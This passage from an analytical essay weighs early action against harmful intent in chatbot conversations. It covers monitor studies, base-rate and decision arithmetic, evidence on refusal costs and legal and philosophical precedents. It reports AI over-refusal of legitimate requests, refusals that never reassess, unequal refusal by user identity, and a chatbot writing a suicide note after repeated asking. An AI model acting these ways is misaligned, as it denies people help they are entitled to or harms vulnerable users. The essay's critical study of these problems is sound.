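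To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 68% of the successful attacks were still detectable, but only about 30% of alarms were correct, compared with 22% if every conversation had been flagged. With only the first two turns, AUROC was 0.61, which is a weak signal but is available at least four turns before any of these attacks succeeded. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guardrail, did no better than chance with the first four turns.

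All of the conversations were attacks, so Ozmen and Majumdar can't say how often the method would flag an honest user, whose conversation might or might not follow a similar path. Their finding about length is probably the most useful, because any test in which the harmful conversations are systematically longer or shorter than the others can make a forecaster look better than it is.

The main results compare as follows:

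| System | What it reads | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, tested by Tran and colleagues | Text of human discussions | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |
| SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues | Model's hidden states before each reply | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| RECAST | Text after each reply | 88.3% | 12.3% | 2.41 turns |
| *AERIC* | Hidden states during a reply | 47% to 74% | At most 10%, in calibration only | 24 to 42 tokens |
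| PsychoPass, by Ozmen and Majumdar | Path of the conversation | About 68%, from six turns | Not measured on honest users | Weak signal after two turns |

The rows come from different data and count different events, so they can't be used to rank the systems. None of the chat systems was trained on data from real people whose later behaviour the researchers knew. Whether the man at the gym is dangerous depends on what he will do that evening, and none of these tests measures how well a machine can predict that.

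### What happens when harm is rare

In most of these tests, about half the conversations were harmful. The share is far lower in ordinary use, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is heading towards harm, and a monitor catches 82% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, the monitor catches 82 of the 100 heading towards harm and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.8% of its flags are correct, with about 122 false alarms for every catch. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 82, but those odds started at only 1 to 9,999.

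With a false alarm rate of 16.6%, the monitor would flag about 166,000 of every million harmless conversations, or about 2,000 for every harmful one it caught. A flag would multiply the odds of harmful intent by only about five. The 16.6% and the 82% detection rate are test results for TurnGate, the monitor from Shen and colleagues, while the 1% is an assumption.

In practice, there would probably be fewer than 2,000 false alarms per catch. TurnGate's rate comes from matched benign conversations, which its developers deliberately made easy to confuse with attacks. Most people ask an assistant about recipes, homework or spreadsheets, and a monitor should rarely flag any of that. If only 1 harmless conversation in 100 resembled an attack, and the monitor flagged 16.6% of those and almost nothing else, there would be about 20 false alarms per catch. But nearly all of them would fall on people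 with an innocent interest in alarming subjects, such as novelists and security researchers, who would have about one in six of their conversations on those subjects flagged.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can still leave many for each correct warning. Raising RECAST's warning threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut its false alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, and the share of failures it forecast fell from 91.8% to 85.7%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, false alarms per correct warning would fall from about 2,000 to about 1,100. Checking each flag with a second monitor can help more if the two make different mistakes. If both tend to flag anyone who mentions poison, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

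Self-harm is more common. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that these estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

If 0.15% of the cases a monitor examined were real, its flags would be much more reliable:

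| Share that is harmful | False alarm rate | Flags that are right | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 122 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.6% | 0.05% | About 2,000 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 8 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 16.6% | 0.7% | 135 |

The comparison is rough, since OpenAI counted users over a week rather than conversations. By its count, only 0.05% of messages contained even implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI was also counting signs that had already appeared, which are easier to detect than signs of future harm. Even so, it accepts that it must tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

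### When early action is worth it

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the assistant does after each one. The earlier test for caution compared the odds that a user means harm with the ratio of the loss caution causes to the harm it prevents. To compare responses, it helps to separate the harm at stake from the share of it that each response prevents.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user means harm, $C$ the cost of the response to an honest user, $H$ the harm that a dangerous user would do on average, and $e$ the share of that harm that the response averts. If the assistant does nothing special, the expected harm is $pH$. If it acts, the expected total is $(1-p)C+p(1-e)H$. Acting is therefore better when

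$$p>\frac{C}{C+eH}.$$

Suppose that a question costs an honest user 1 unit and averts 20% of the harm, while a refusal costs 20 units and averts 60%. These values are only illustrative. A refusal beats a question when its extra benefit, $0.4pH$, is greater than its extra cost, $19(1-p)$, which gives the last row of this table:

| Comparison | If $H$ is 1,000 | If $H$ is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A question beats doing nothing above | 0.5% | 0.05% |
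| A refusal beats doing nothing above | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| A refusal beats a question above | 4.5% | 0.5% |

With these numbers, the assistant should carry on as usual at very low probabilities, ask a question at somewhat higher ones, and refuse only above the threshold in the last row. *TRACE* describes a model with a similar range of responses. It scores each conversation from 1 to 5, answers normally at 1 or 2, engages cautiously at 3 (a harmful direction), and declines at 4 or 5. However, these scores represent types of conversation, not probabilities.

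The rule also shows that a monitor can be useful even if nearly all its flags are wrong. If 0.8% of its flags are right, the assistant should ask a question when $H$ is 1,000 and refuse when $H$ is 10,000. If only 0.05% are right, a question is barely worth asking even when $H$ is 10,000.

The invented odds of 1 to 100 for the man asking about the gym make $p$ about 1%. At that value, the assistant should ask him a question if $H$ is 1,000 and refuse if $H$ is 10,000. But nobody can estimate $H$ to within a factor of ten, because it averages over men who would attack a former partner, men who would shout at her in a car park and men who would drive home without getting out of the car. Anyone can look up the class time, so $C$ and $e$ for refusing to give it should both be far below the table's values for a refusal.

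### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires a probability, and a forecaster's score usually isn't one. If a system learned from data in which half the conversations were harmful, as RECAST did, its scores assume that proportion. When such a system gives a conversation a 99% chance of being harmful, but only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful where it is used, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1%. An assistant that took the 99% literally would refuse when perhaps it should have asked a question.

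The share of harm that a response averts, $e$, is even less certain. The Australian experiments with warnings measured only a single click. The share also differs between people and may be close to zero for those with a settled plan, who are often the most dangerous. If a refusal worsens someone's grievance, $e$ could be negative, and then no probability is high enough to justify refusing on these grounds.

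How much a false alarm harms an honest user depends on how long the response lasts. Once Ma and colleagues' monitor has triggered a refusal, it refuses every later message without reassessing the conversation. They argue that reassessing would only give an attacker a chance to word the request better, and that in security work missing an attack is worse than failing to undo a false alarm. But an honest user then loses the whole conversation because of one misread message, so a value of $C$ based on a single refusal is much too low. Gemma 2's later forecasts corrected half of its false alarms on Reddit as the discussion went on, and a system that never reassesses a conversation can't make such corrections.

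Adding up the harm from mistakes also hides who bears it. The rule treats 100 false alarms spread over 100 people the same as 100 false alarms that all fall on one nurse who asks about overdoses for her job. Even if the total harm is acceptable, it may be unfair for her to bear all of it.

Finally, the rule treats each response as if it were the last, so it undervalues questions. A question can avert harm directly, and the answer may also let the assistant make a much better choice on the next turn. The rule also gives the assistant no good way to decide when to stop asking. If the man gives a believable reason for going to the gym, the odds that he means harm fall from 1:100 to 1:150, a probability of about 0.7%. With $H$ at 1,000, the rule would have the assistant ask him again, because it counts a second question as averting as much harm as the first.

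## What early action costs people who mean no harm

The rule for when to act depends on $C$, the loss a cautious response causes an honest user. Researchers have measured parts of this loss, mainly the information honest users miss and how they feel about missing it. OpenAI's test on ordinary chats found no loss of quality, but it probably included few of the people who ask alarming questions for good reasons, and they bear most of the loss.

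### Explaining yourself after an unhelpful answer

An honest user who gets an unhelpful answer can explain why he wants to know. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CarryOnBench to measure how much that helps. The test pairs each of 398 harmful-sounding requests with a harmless purpose, adapted from an earlier dataset that human annotators had validated. In one example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media is taking a marketing course.

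For each purpose, the team drew up a checklist of the information such a user would need, averaging 18 items, and removed anything that could enable harm. They then tested 14 models in 5,970 conversations, with another language model writing the user's messages. A model's score is the share of the checklist that it covered:

| What the user did | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
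| Asked the alarming question and nothing else | 10.5% | 37.6% |
| Stated the harmless purpose in the same message | 25.1% | 72.1% |
| Asked, then kept talking without explaining | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Asked, then explained in later messages | 37.0% | 75.2% |

The first two rows show that the models could have given a good deal more information than they initially did. The last row looks better than the second partly because a long conversation gives a model several replies in which to cover the checklist. Comparing the last two rows is fairer because both involve long conversations. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, for example, covered 15.3% of the checklist when the user didn't explain and 52.5% when he did.

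When the user explained his purpose after a refusal, the next reply scored 16.4 percentage points above that model's average. When he complained about the refusal or merely reworded his request, it scored 7.1 points below. The models had some reason to hold firm, because a complaint doesn't help to tell honest users from dishonest ones. But honest people often complain when they feel insulted, and this natural reaction can get them a worse reply.

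Replies to remarks such as "I see, okay" scored lower still, at 16.1 points below average. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues suggest that models become more suspicious of users who disengage. A simpler explanation is that someone who says "I see, okay" hasn't asked for anything.

Suppose an assistant declines to tell the man when his former partner's class ends. If he replies that he has a box of her things, the assistant can suggest leaving it at the front desk. But if he replies "Why won't you just tell me?", he will probably get another refusal. He wouldn't have to guess that the box matters if the assistant asked why he wanted to know.

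### Why a strict first refusal made little difference

Explanations also led the models to give more dangerous answers. A separate model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or more counted as harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful first reply in 7.9% of conversations, and at least one harmful reply in 12.2% of those where the user went on to explain. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the share rose from 9.4% to 65.0%.

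Zheng, Morgan and colleagues call the second pattern *unsafe recovery*, in which a model becomes more helpful but disproportionately less safe. In *redundant recovery*, a model appears to become more helpful but mostly repeats what it has already told the user. GPT-5-mini covered more of the checklist than any other commercial model in the test, but also repeated itself more than the others.

The team also sorted the conversations by how much of the answer the first reply gave. Once users had explained themselves, conversations that began with a refusal reached about the same harmfulness, between 3.0 and 3.3, as those that began with most of the answer. Each conversation is scored by its most harmful reply, so an early refusal doesn't lower the score if a later reply is harmful. Some of the rise in harmfulness comes from the length of the conversation alone, since harmfulness also rose, though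 less, when users never explained themselves.

A strict first refusal therefore delayed honest users and stopped only those who gave up. It would probably have stopped few determined liars, because the models couldn't check anyone's purpose. A user who had invented the marketing course would have received the same replies. If developers make models stay wary after an explanation, they will hold back more liars but also keep the marketing student from getting his answer. Fitting the help to the stated purpose seems better, and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that it is at least partly feasible. Its coverage of the checklist rose from 20.2% to 49.9%, with only a small increase in harmful replies.

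Unlike some real users, the simulated users never left and could always explain their purpose. Human judges found 82.1% of a sample of their messages natural. Because every purpose was harmless, CarryOnBench can't measure how often a model would give in to a dangerous user. Its requests sound alarming from the first message, so it measures over-refusal more directly than early action in a conversation that becomes alarming gradually. The models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest.

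### How people react to being refused

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to estimate how often refusals make real users leave. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the subject of the request.

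Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smaller for the two later versions in the data. All the models are now old, and the people who used them on research platforms may be more tolerant than most.

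The drop also depended on who was using the model. With GPT-4o it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample of riskier conversations. When GPT-3.5-turbo users sent a non-empty message after a refusal, 78% of those messages retried or escalated the request. Refusals may therefore drive away casual users more readily than persistent ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a safeguard should do. But Kireyev measured only whether people carried on, and some of those who left may have given up on something harmful.

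How an assistant refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a request and then rate the reply, collecting 3,840 ratings in total. Participants disliked flat refusals most. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as flat refusals did. The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings.

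This is good evidence that people prefer partial answers, but they may prefer them partly because they don't notice what is missing. The partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out, which Anthropic's rules for Claude would forbid. Participants also liked full answers best when they imagined a malicious purpose. Their ratings measure how pleasant a reply is to receive, which is part of $C$, but not whether the model should have given it.

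Giving a reason makes a refusal easier to accept, at least when there are few refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and answers. When the system refused to answer two of the questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones.

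The system in that experiment refused because it lacked information, so its refusals did not imply that it suspected anyone. Refusals that do imply suspicion may hurt more. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examined how people react to different styles of feedback from a chatbot. Some participants felt guilty or annoyed when the chatbot challenged them, and one found it strange that it questioned a decision not to vote.

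For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations and interviewed 16 of them. Both groups included users and mental health professionals. One user had told a model that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user said she felt ashamed the first time a model told her that a subject was inappropriate.

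Several users wanted the model to ask what they meant before it refused. These accounts come from very few people, since only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had been refused in this setting. The team also drew its example scenarios from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Still, the accounts suggest that a false alarm can make a user trust the model less, as well as leave him without an answer.

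### Who bears the cost

Most honest users will rarely trigger a warning sign, but a few will trigger one every week because of their work or circumstances. How often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on research prompts and found refusal rates that differed by up to 94.5 percentage points. On harmless prompts about established proteins and published methods, at least twelve models refused less than 7% of the time. Among the American models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused the most.

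A biologist at a university can switch to another model, though it may be worse. Comparable figures are hard to find for security researchers, clinicians, novelists or victims of abuse, so we have to estimate the size of their burden mostly from what they ask.

A security researcher has to understand an attack to defend against it, and her questions can be identical to an attacker's. A doctor who asks what dose of a drug is fatal may have a patient in front of him. If the assistant refuses, he can look it up elsewhere, but he loses time that the patient may not have. A novelist can usually wait and can reword a scene, so each refusal does her little harm, but she may be refused in every chapter.

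Early action is probably hardest on victims of abuse. Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner writes about him angrily, then asks when he is likely to be at the gym, because she wants to fetch her passport while he is out. Her messages look much like those of the man with the box. Even a mild question that suits him, such as "Does she know you're coming?", would be wrong for her, because she is safer if her former partner doesn't know. A warning about stalking might repeat something her former partner has accused her of.

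Explaining is also harder for some people than for others. The marketing student in CarryOnBench loses nothing by mentioning his course, but the woman would have to describe the abuse to a company's software, perhaps on a device her former partner can read. An assistant that helps only people who explain themselves well will favour those with respectable reasons and good English.

The way a person writes can also affect how a model treats them, even when the request is the same. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B withheld information more often from users whose short biographies described them as less educated, less fluent in English or foreign. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

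Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models on 2,219 prompts about race, gender, religion and politics. Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was a Black man than when he said he was a white man. It was 1.8 points less likely to refuse a man who said he was Singaporean. Gemma refused less often when instructions in African American or Singaporean English replaced the stated identity. Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

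These differences are weaker evidence of suspicion than they first appear. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright blocks, and the largest number of those went to the man who said he was white. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías also used a single wording for each identity and dialect, so an odd phrase could account for part of the effect. Still, a user who gets an evasion has to ask again, and with this model some people had to do so more often than others.

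A system that looks for warning signs could add to this inequality. If it learned from discussions like those of the Wikipedia editors, where direct questions were a warning sign and thanks were reassuring, it might flag people whose English is blunt because it is their third language. Nobody seems to have tested the current monitors for this bias.

### People in distress who might stop talking

A person in despair may take caution as rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm, because it ends a conversation that felt like therapy and may leave the user isolated. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. A mental health professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed predicted that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

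Feelings about a refusal can also change. One user in the same study felt angry and sad, as though he were losing a friend, when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, whereas a woman in the study avoided crisis lines because she feared a call could bring the police to her door. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, the people surveyed rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effects at 4.07, close to neutral.

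Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how much a person may tell a chatbot and nobody else. She was 29 and had been looking for work when she died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a republished NPR story, reports that her friends and parents did not know how bad things were and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop, much of it with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry.

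Rottenberg had created Harry with a prompt from Reddit. Her mother, Laura Reiley, explains in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* that the prompt's main instruction was not to betray Rottenberg's confidence. ChatGPT praised her courage, suggested professional help and a safety plan, and gave her the number of a crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked.

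People can use her case to argue either way. Someone who fears driving users away can point out that she confided in ChatGPT because she expected it to keep her secret, and that she might have told nobody if it had become guarded. But Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have reached the people around her, and her daughter might still be alive.

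Nobody can know which of them is right. ChatGPT mostly stayed agreeable and Rottenberg kept writing, so her case doesn't show a user leaving because an assistant became cautious. She also came back after it had given her the crisis line and after it had refused to write the note, so some caution didn't drive her away. Because she told ChatGPT that she planned to end her life, and named a time, her case is better evidence about how an assistant should respond to a plain statement of intent than about whether it should act on faint signs. It also involves an older version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened the chatbot's responses.

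NPR shared the log with the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to raise the subject. This kind of early action keeps the conversation going while directing it towards other people.

Current chatbots rarely ask users what is stopping them from seeking help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In each, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued to the tenth. The chatbots urged users to seek help in 8,818 replies, and asked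 what was stopping them in only 2.0% of those.

Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the isolation that Reiley describes. But the four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this phase, even when they no longer made referrals. Nepal and colleagues don't say how persistent a chatbot should be, and their experiment couldn't show this because the scripted user kept writing whatever the chatbot did. A real person might close the window after hearing the same advice three times.

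OpenAI has since added an option that may carry less risk of driving people away. In May 2026 it began letting users name a trusted contact, who must agree to the role. If a conversation raises a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and warns that OpenAI may do so too. Trained staff review the case before sending a short notice that includes none of the chat. Because the user chose the contact in advance, the notice is less of a betrayal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people can avoid the feature by using another account.

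### Are these costs small beside a death?

Reiley has argued for going further. She told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that a chatbot should have a way to alert the authorities when a person states a plan to kill themselves on a particular day. A death like her daughter's matters far more than a novelist's annoyance or the time a student spends explaining his marketing course.

For mild responses, this reply is very convincing. If a question takes ten seconds to answer, 2,000 harmless people would spend less than six hours in total answering it, and almost anyone would accept that in exchange for one life. But this depends on the question saving that life, and no trial has yet shown that an assistant's questions save lives. The reply is also weaker for refusals that leave a doctor without a dose or a woman without a safe time to fetch her passport, because those refusals can endanger someone.

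With people in distress, the reply assumes that only inaction can lead to a death. If caution drives some of them away, there may be deaths on both sides. Let $q$ be the share of suicidal users who stop talking because of a cautious response. Let $s$ be the amount by which the response lowers the risk of death for each person who stays, and $d$ the amount by which leaving raises it for each person who goes. The response saves lives overall only if

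$$(1-q)\,s>q\,d.$$

If one person in ten leaves, the response does more good than harm overall only if it helps each person who stays more than a ninth as much as it harms each person who leaves. A good response could easily do that. But nobody has measured the benefit to those who stay ($s$) or the harm to those who leave ($d$), and the only figures close to the share who leave ($q$) are Kireyev's, which come from general users of older models, not people in crisis.

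The inequality favours responses that keep people talking, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts, which research on people in other settings suggests is safe. Ending the chat does badly because it makes everyone leave. But $d$ is negative when the conversation itself is making the person worse or keeping them from telling anyone else, and the best outcome then would be for them to leave and talk to a friend or a therapist. Reiley thinks her daughter's conversation was like that. An assistant would find it very hard to recognise such a conversation, since someone who confides only in a chatbot can type the same words as someone who also confides in a friend.

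## Whether predicted intent is a fair reason to limit someone

A policy can do more good than harm overall and still treat someone unfairly. On the invented odds used earlier, about 99 of every 100 men who send the messages about the breakup and the gym mean no harm. If an assistant gives all of them less help because of what one might do, the other 99 can reasonably complain that they did nothing to deserve it. Philosophers and judges have long dealt with versions of this complaint, mostly in cases where the state imposed the limits.

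### Harm to others and harm to oneself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the only good reason to force an adult to do or not do something is to prevent harm to others. He thought people may argue or plead with someone for his own good, but may not compel him.

This *harm principle* allows interference with the man asking about the gym, since the person at risk is his former partner. It doesn't specify how sure anyone must be before interfering. Mill thought that someone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" needn't stand by until it happens. But in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he warned that the power to prevent crime is far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost anything a free person does could make some offence easier. Asking where people park is one example.

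Mill favoured a compromise on the sale of poisons. A ban would wrong the many honest buyers, so he wanted sellers to keep a register of who bought poison, how much, and for what purpose. That might put off a would-be murderer without stopping anyone else, and the seller wouldn't have to guess who was dangerous. A clarifying question from an assistant has some of the same advantages.

Interfering with someone for his own good is *paternalism*, and it needs a further justification. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the bystander may hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Mill made exceptions for children and people who are delirious or too agitated to think properly.

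Those exceptions cover much of what worries developers, including psychosis, acute suicidal crises and the teenagers for whom OpenAI has set stricter limits. They don't cover a calm adult who asks about climbing alone or fasting for a week. An assistant that limits someone for his own sake therefore needs evidence both that he is in danger and that his judgement is impaired.

According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), California already requires developers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and New York requires reasonable efforts to detect them. Both laws call for referring users to crisis services. The paper argues that these laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and miss distress that emerges gradually. That is a real gap, but an adult's plain statement that he is thinking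 of harming himself is a better reason to doubt his judgement than a mood that a model has inferred. A referral is easy to justify in either case because he can ignore it.

### Preparation, attempt and changing one's mind

A man who buys a knife because he wants to kill someone, and then goes home, has generally not committed attempted murder. English law requires an attempt to involve an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school's lavatories and left behind a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape, but had not approached any pupil. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment.

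The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for US states, sets the threshold earlier. It requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Lying in wait for a victim or scouting the place of a planned crime can qualify.

People shouldn't be punished for early preparations because these usually have innocent explanations, and many people who plan a crime never go through with it. Punishing them at that stage would come close to punishing thoughts. It would also weaken their reason to stop, because someone who already faces a murderer's sentence for buying a knife has less to lose by using it. The Model Penal Code even gives a defence to someone who has begun an attempt and then voluntarily and completely abandons it.

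Lawmakers make exceptions where waiting is especially dangerous. In the United Kingdom, for instance, preparing an act of terrorism is itself a crime. This is similar to the view that an assistant should refuse to help with a mass-casualty weapon on much weaker evidence than it would need to refuse to help with a class timetable.

The five messages about the gym fall far short of an attempt under either standard. That limits punishment but still allows other responses. Police officers can question a man with a rope outside a school without charging him, and a shop can decline to sell him the rope. Refusing to give the class time also leaves the man who asked as free to change his mind as before. An accusation might make that harder, because someone who believes others have already judged him may see less point in stopping.

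What someone writes can itself be a crime. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) discuss one such case in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* Police arrested a Florida woman on a charge of making written threats after Anthropic reported what she had written to Claude. Some laws of this kind require that another person received the threat or could have seen it, so a court would have to decide whether text written only to an AI counts. Cheon and colleagues argue that even when a company is right to report a conversation to prevent violence, prosecutors need a separate justification for using it to punish the user.

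### A punishment or a declined sale

An assistant that declines to look up a class time is acting more like a shopkeeper who won't sell a can of petrol to a customer shouting about his neighbour than like someone handing out a punishment. The shopkeeper doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, because he is deciding what he will take part in and the customer has no right to his help. Punishment usually means that someone in authority imposes a loss on a person for doing wrong. Nobody has found the man who asked for the class time guilty of anything, and he loses only help that he can easily replace.

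The comparison gets weaker as the response becomes more severe. If a company pauses a user's account, or stores a note that makes the assistant more guarded in later chats, it imposes a lasting loss because of what the user said. That is more like a penalty, so it requires better evidence and some way to correct mistakes.

The number of people who use the assistant also matters. If one shopkeeper misjudges a customer, the customer can try another, who will judge him afresh. Cheon and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. If a model misjudges a certain way of talking, it may misjudge everyone who talks that way, every time they come back. English common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers unless they had a good reason to refuse, and travellers with nowhere else to go depended on it. Mill, too, objected to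 restrictions on sales because of their effect on the buyer. He was writing about restrictions by the state, but he thought social pressure could be as oppressive as law.

A company whose assistant serves so many people therefore owes them more than a shopkeeper does, including published rules. At present those rules are vague even about the most serious response, which is referral to the police. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral. But having more users also brings more danger, because a company with hundreds of millions of them will certainly serve someone who is planning a murder, while a shopkeeper may never meet such a customer.

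### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Restricting one person because similar people often offend seems wrong even when the odds are high. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, illustrates this with Mrs Smith, who crashes at night while avoiding a taxi weaving across the road. She can't see its colour. Six in ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 0.6. A civil court only requires that this be more likely than not, yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

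A higher probability doesn't remove the unease. In Thomson's other example, Tice fires 95 shotgun pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills the man. There is a 95% chance that it was Tice's, but convicting Tice of murder on that basis alone still seems wrong.

Thomson suggests that such cases lack evidence with the right causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the color of the taxi would explain why it looked red to him. The proportion of red taxis in town has no such connection with the crash. She also argues that a correct verdict shouldn't be just luck, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

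Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) offer a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They ask whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten bought tickets. The chance that John, who was there, got in without paying is 99%. But a conviction based on the attendance figures fails the test, because the figures would have been the same if he had bought a ticket, and the court would still have convicted him. A conviction based on a video of him climbing the fence would pass.

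Suppose an assistant became guarded because the user was a man and most people who stalk a former partner are men. It would be treating him as the court would treat Red Cab, because he would be a man whatever he planned to do. His own words are better evidence because he chose to write them and his state of mind helps to explain them.

But they are better evidence of some things than of others. Thomson points out that Mrs Smith's testimony is individual evidence that a taxi caused the crash but not that a red one did, because nothing suggests that the colour affected whether she recognised it as a taxi. Similarly, "she will regret leaving" is individual evidence that the man is hurt or angry, because he probably wouldn't have written it if he were neither. It is much weaker evidence that he plans to hurt her, because he could easily have written it without any such plan. To infer a plan from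 his anger, the assistant has to rely mainly on how often angry people become violent, which is a fact about other people.

His question about when the class ends is fairly good evidence about him in particular that he wants to be at the gym when she comes out, since he would have little other reason to ask. It doesn't show whether he is bringing a box or a weapon. But surprising a woman who has stopped answering him is a problem in itself, so the assistant can decline to help him do it without first deciding that he is violent.

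An explicit plan to shoot someone passes both tests much more easily, since few people without such a plan would write one down as their own. Novelists are an exception, but the rest of the conversation may show that they are writing fiction.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If one legal system had philosophically better evidence but another convicted fewer innocent people, they would want their children to live under the second. They object to statistical evidence mainly for practical reasons. If courts convict on attendance figures, John will be punished whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one instead of climbing the fence. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they repeat that their case for changing the law is based on incentives.

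The same argument applies to an assistant, although the incentive is different. If the assistant becomes guarded whenever someone mentions a former partner and a gym, a user gets a guarded answer even if he means no harm, and he can get a better one by leaving the former partner out.

### The Tarasoff ruling

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist asked the campus police to help confine him. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October he killed her.

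In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the man who killed her for failing to protect her. It didn't decide whether the therapists had been negligent. Under the ruling, when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

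The law doesn't usually require people to control what others do. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police also knew about Poddar, but the court found that they had no such relationship with him and therefore no duty to warn Tarasoff.

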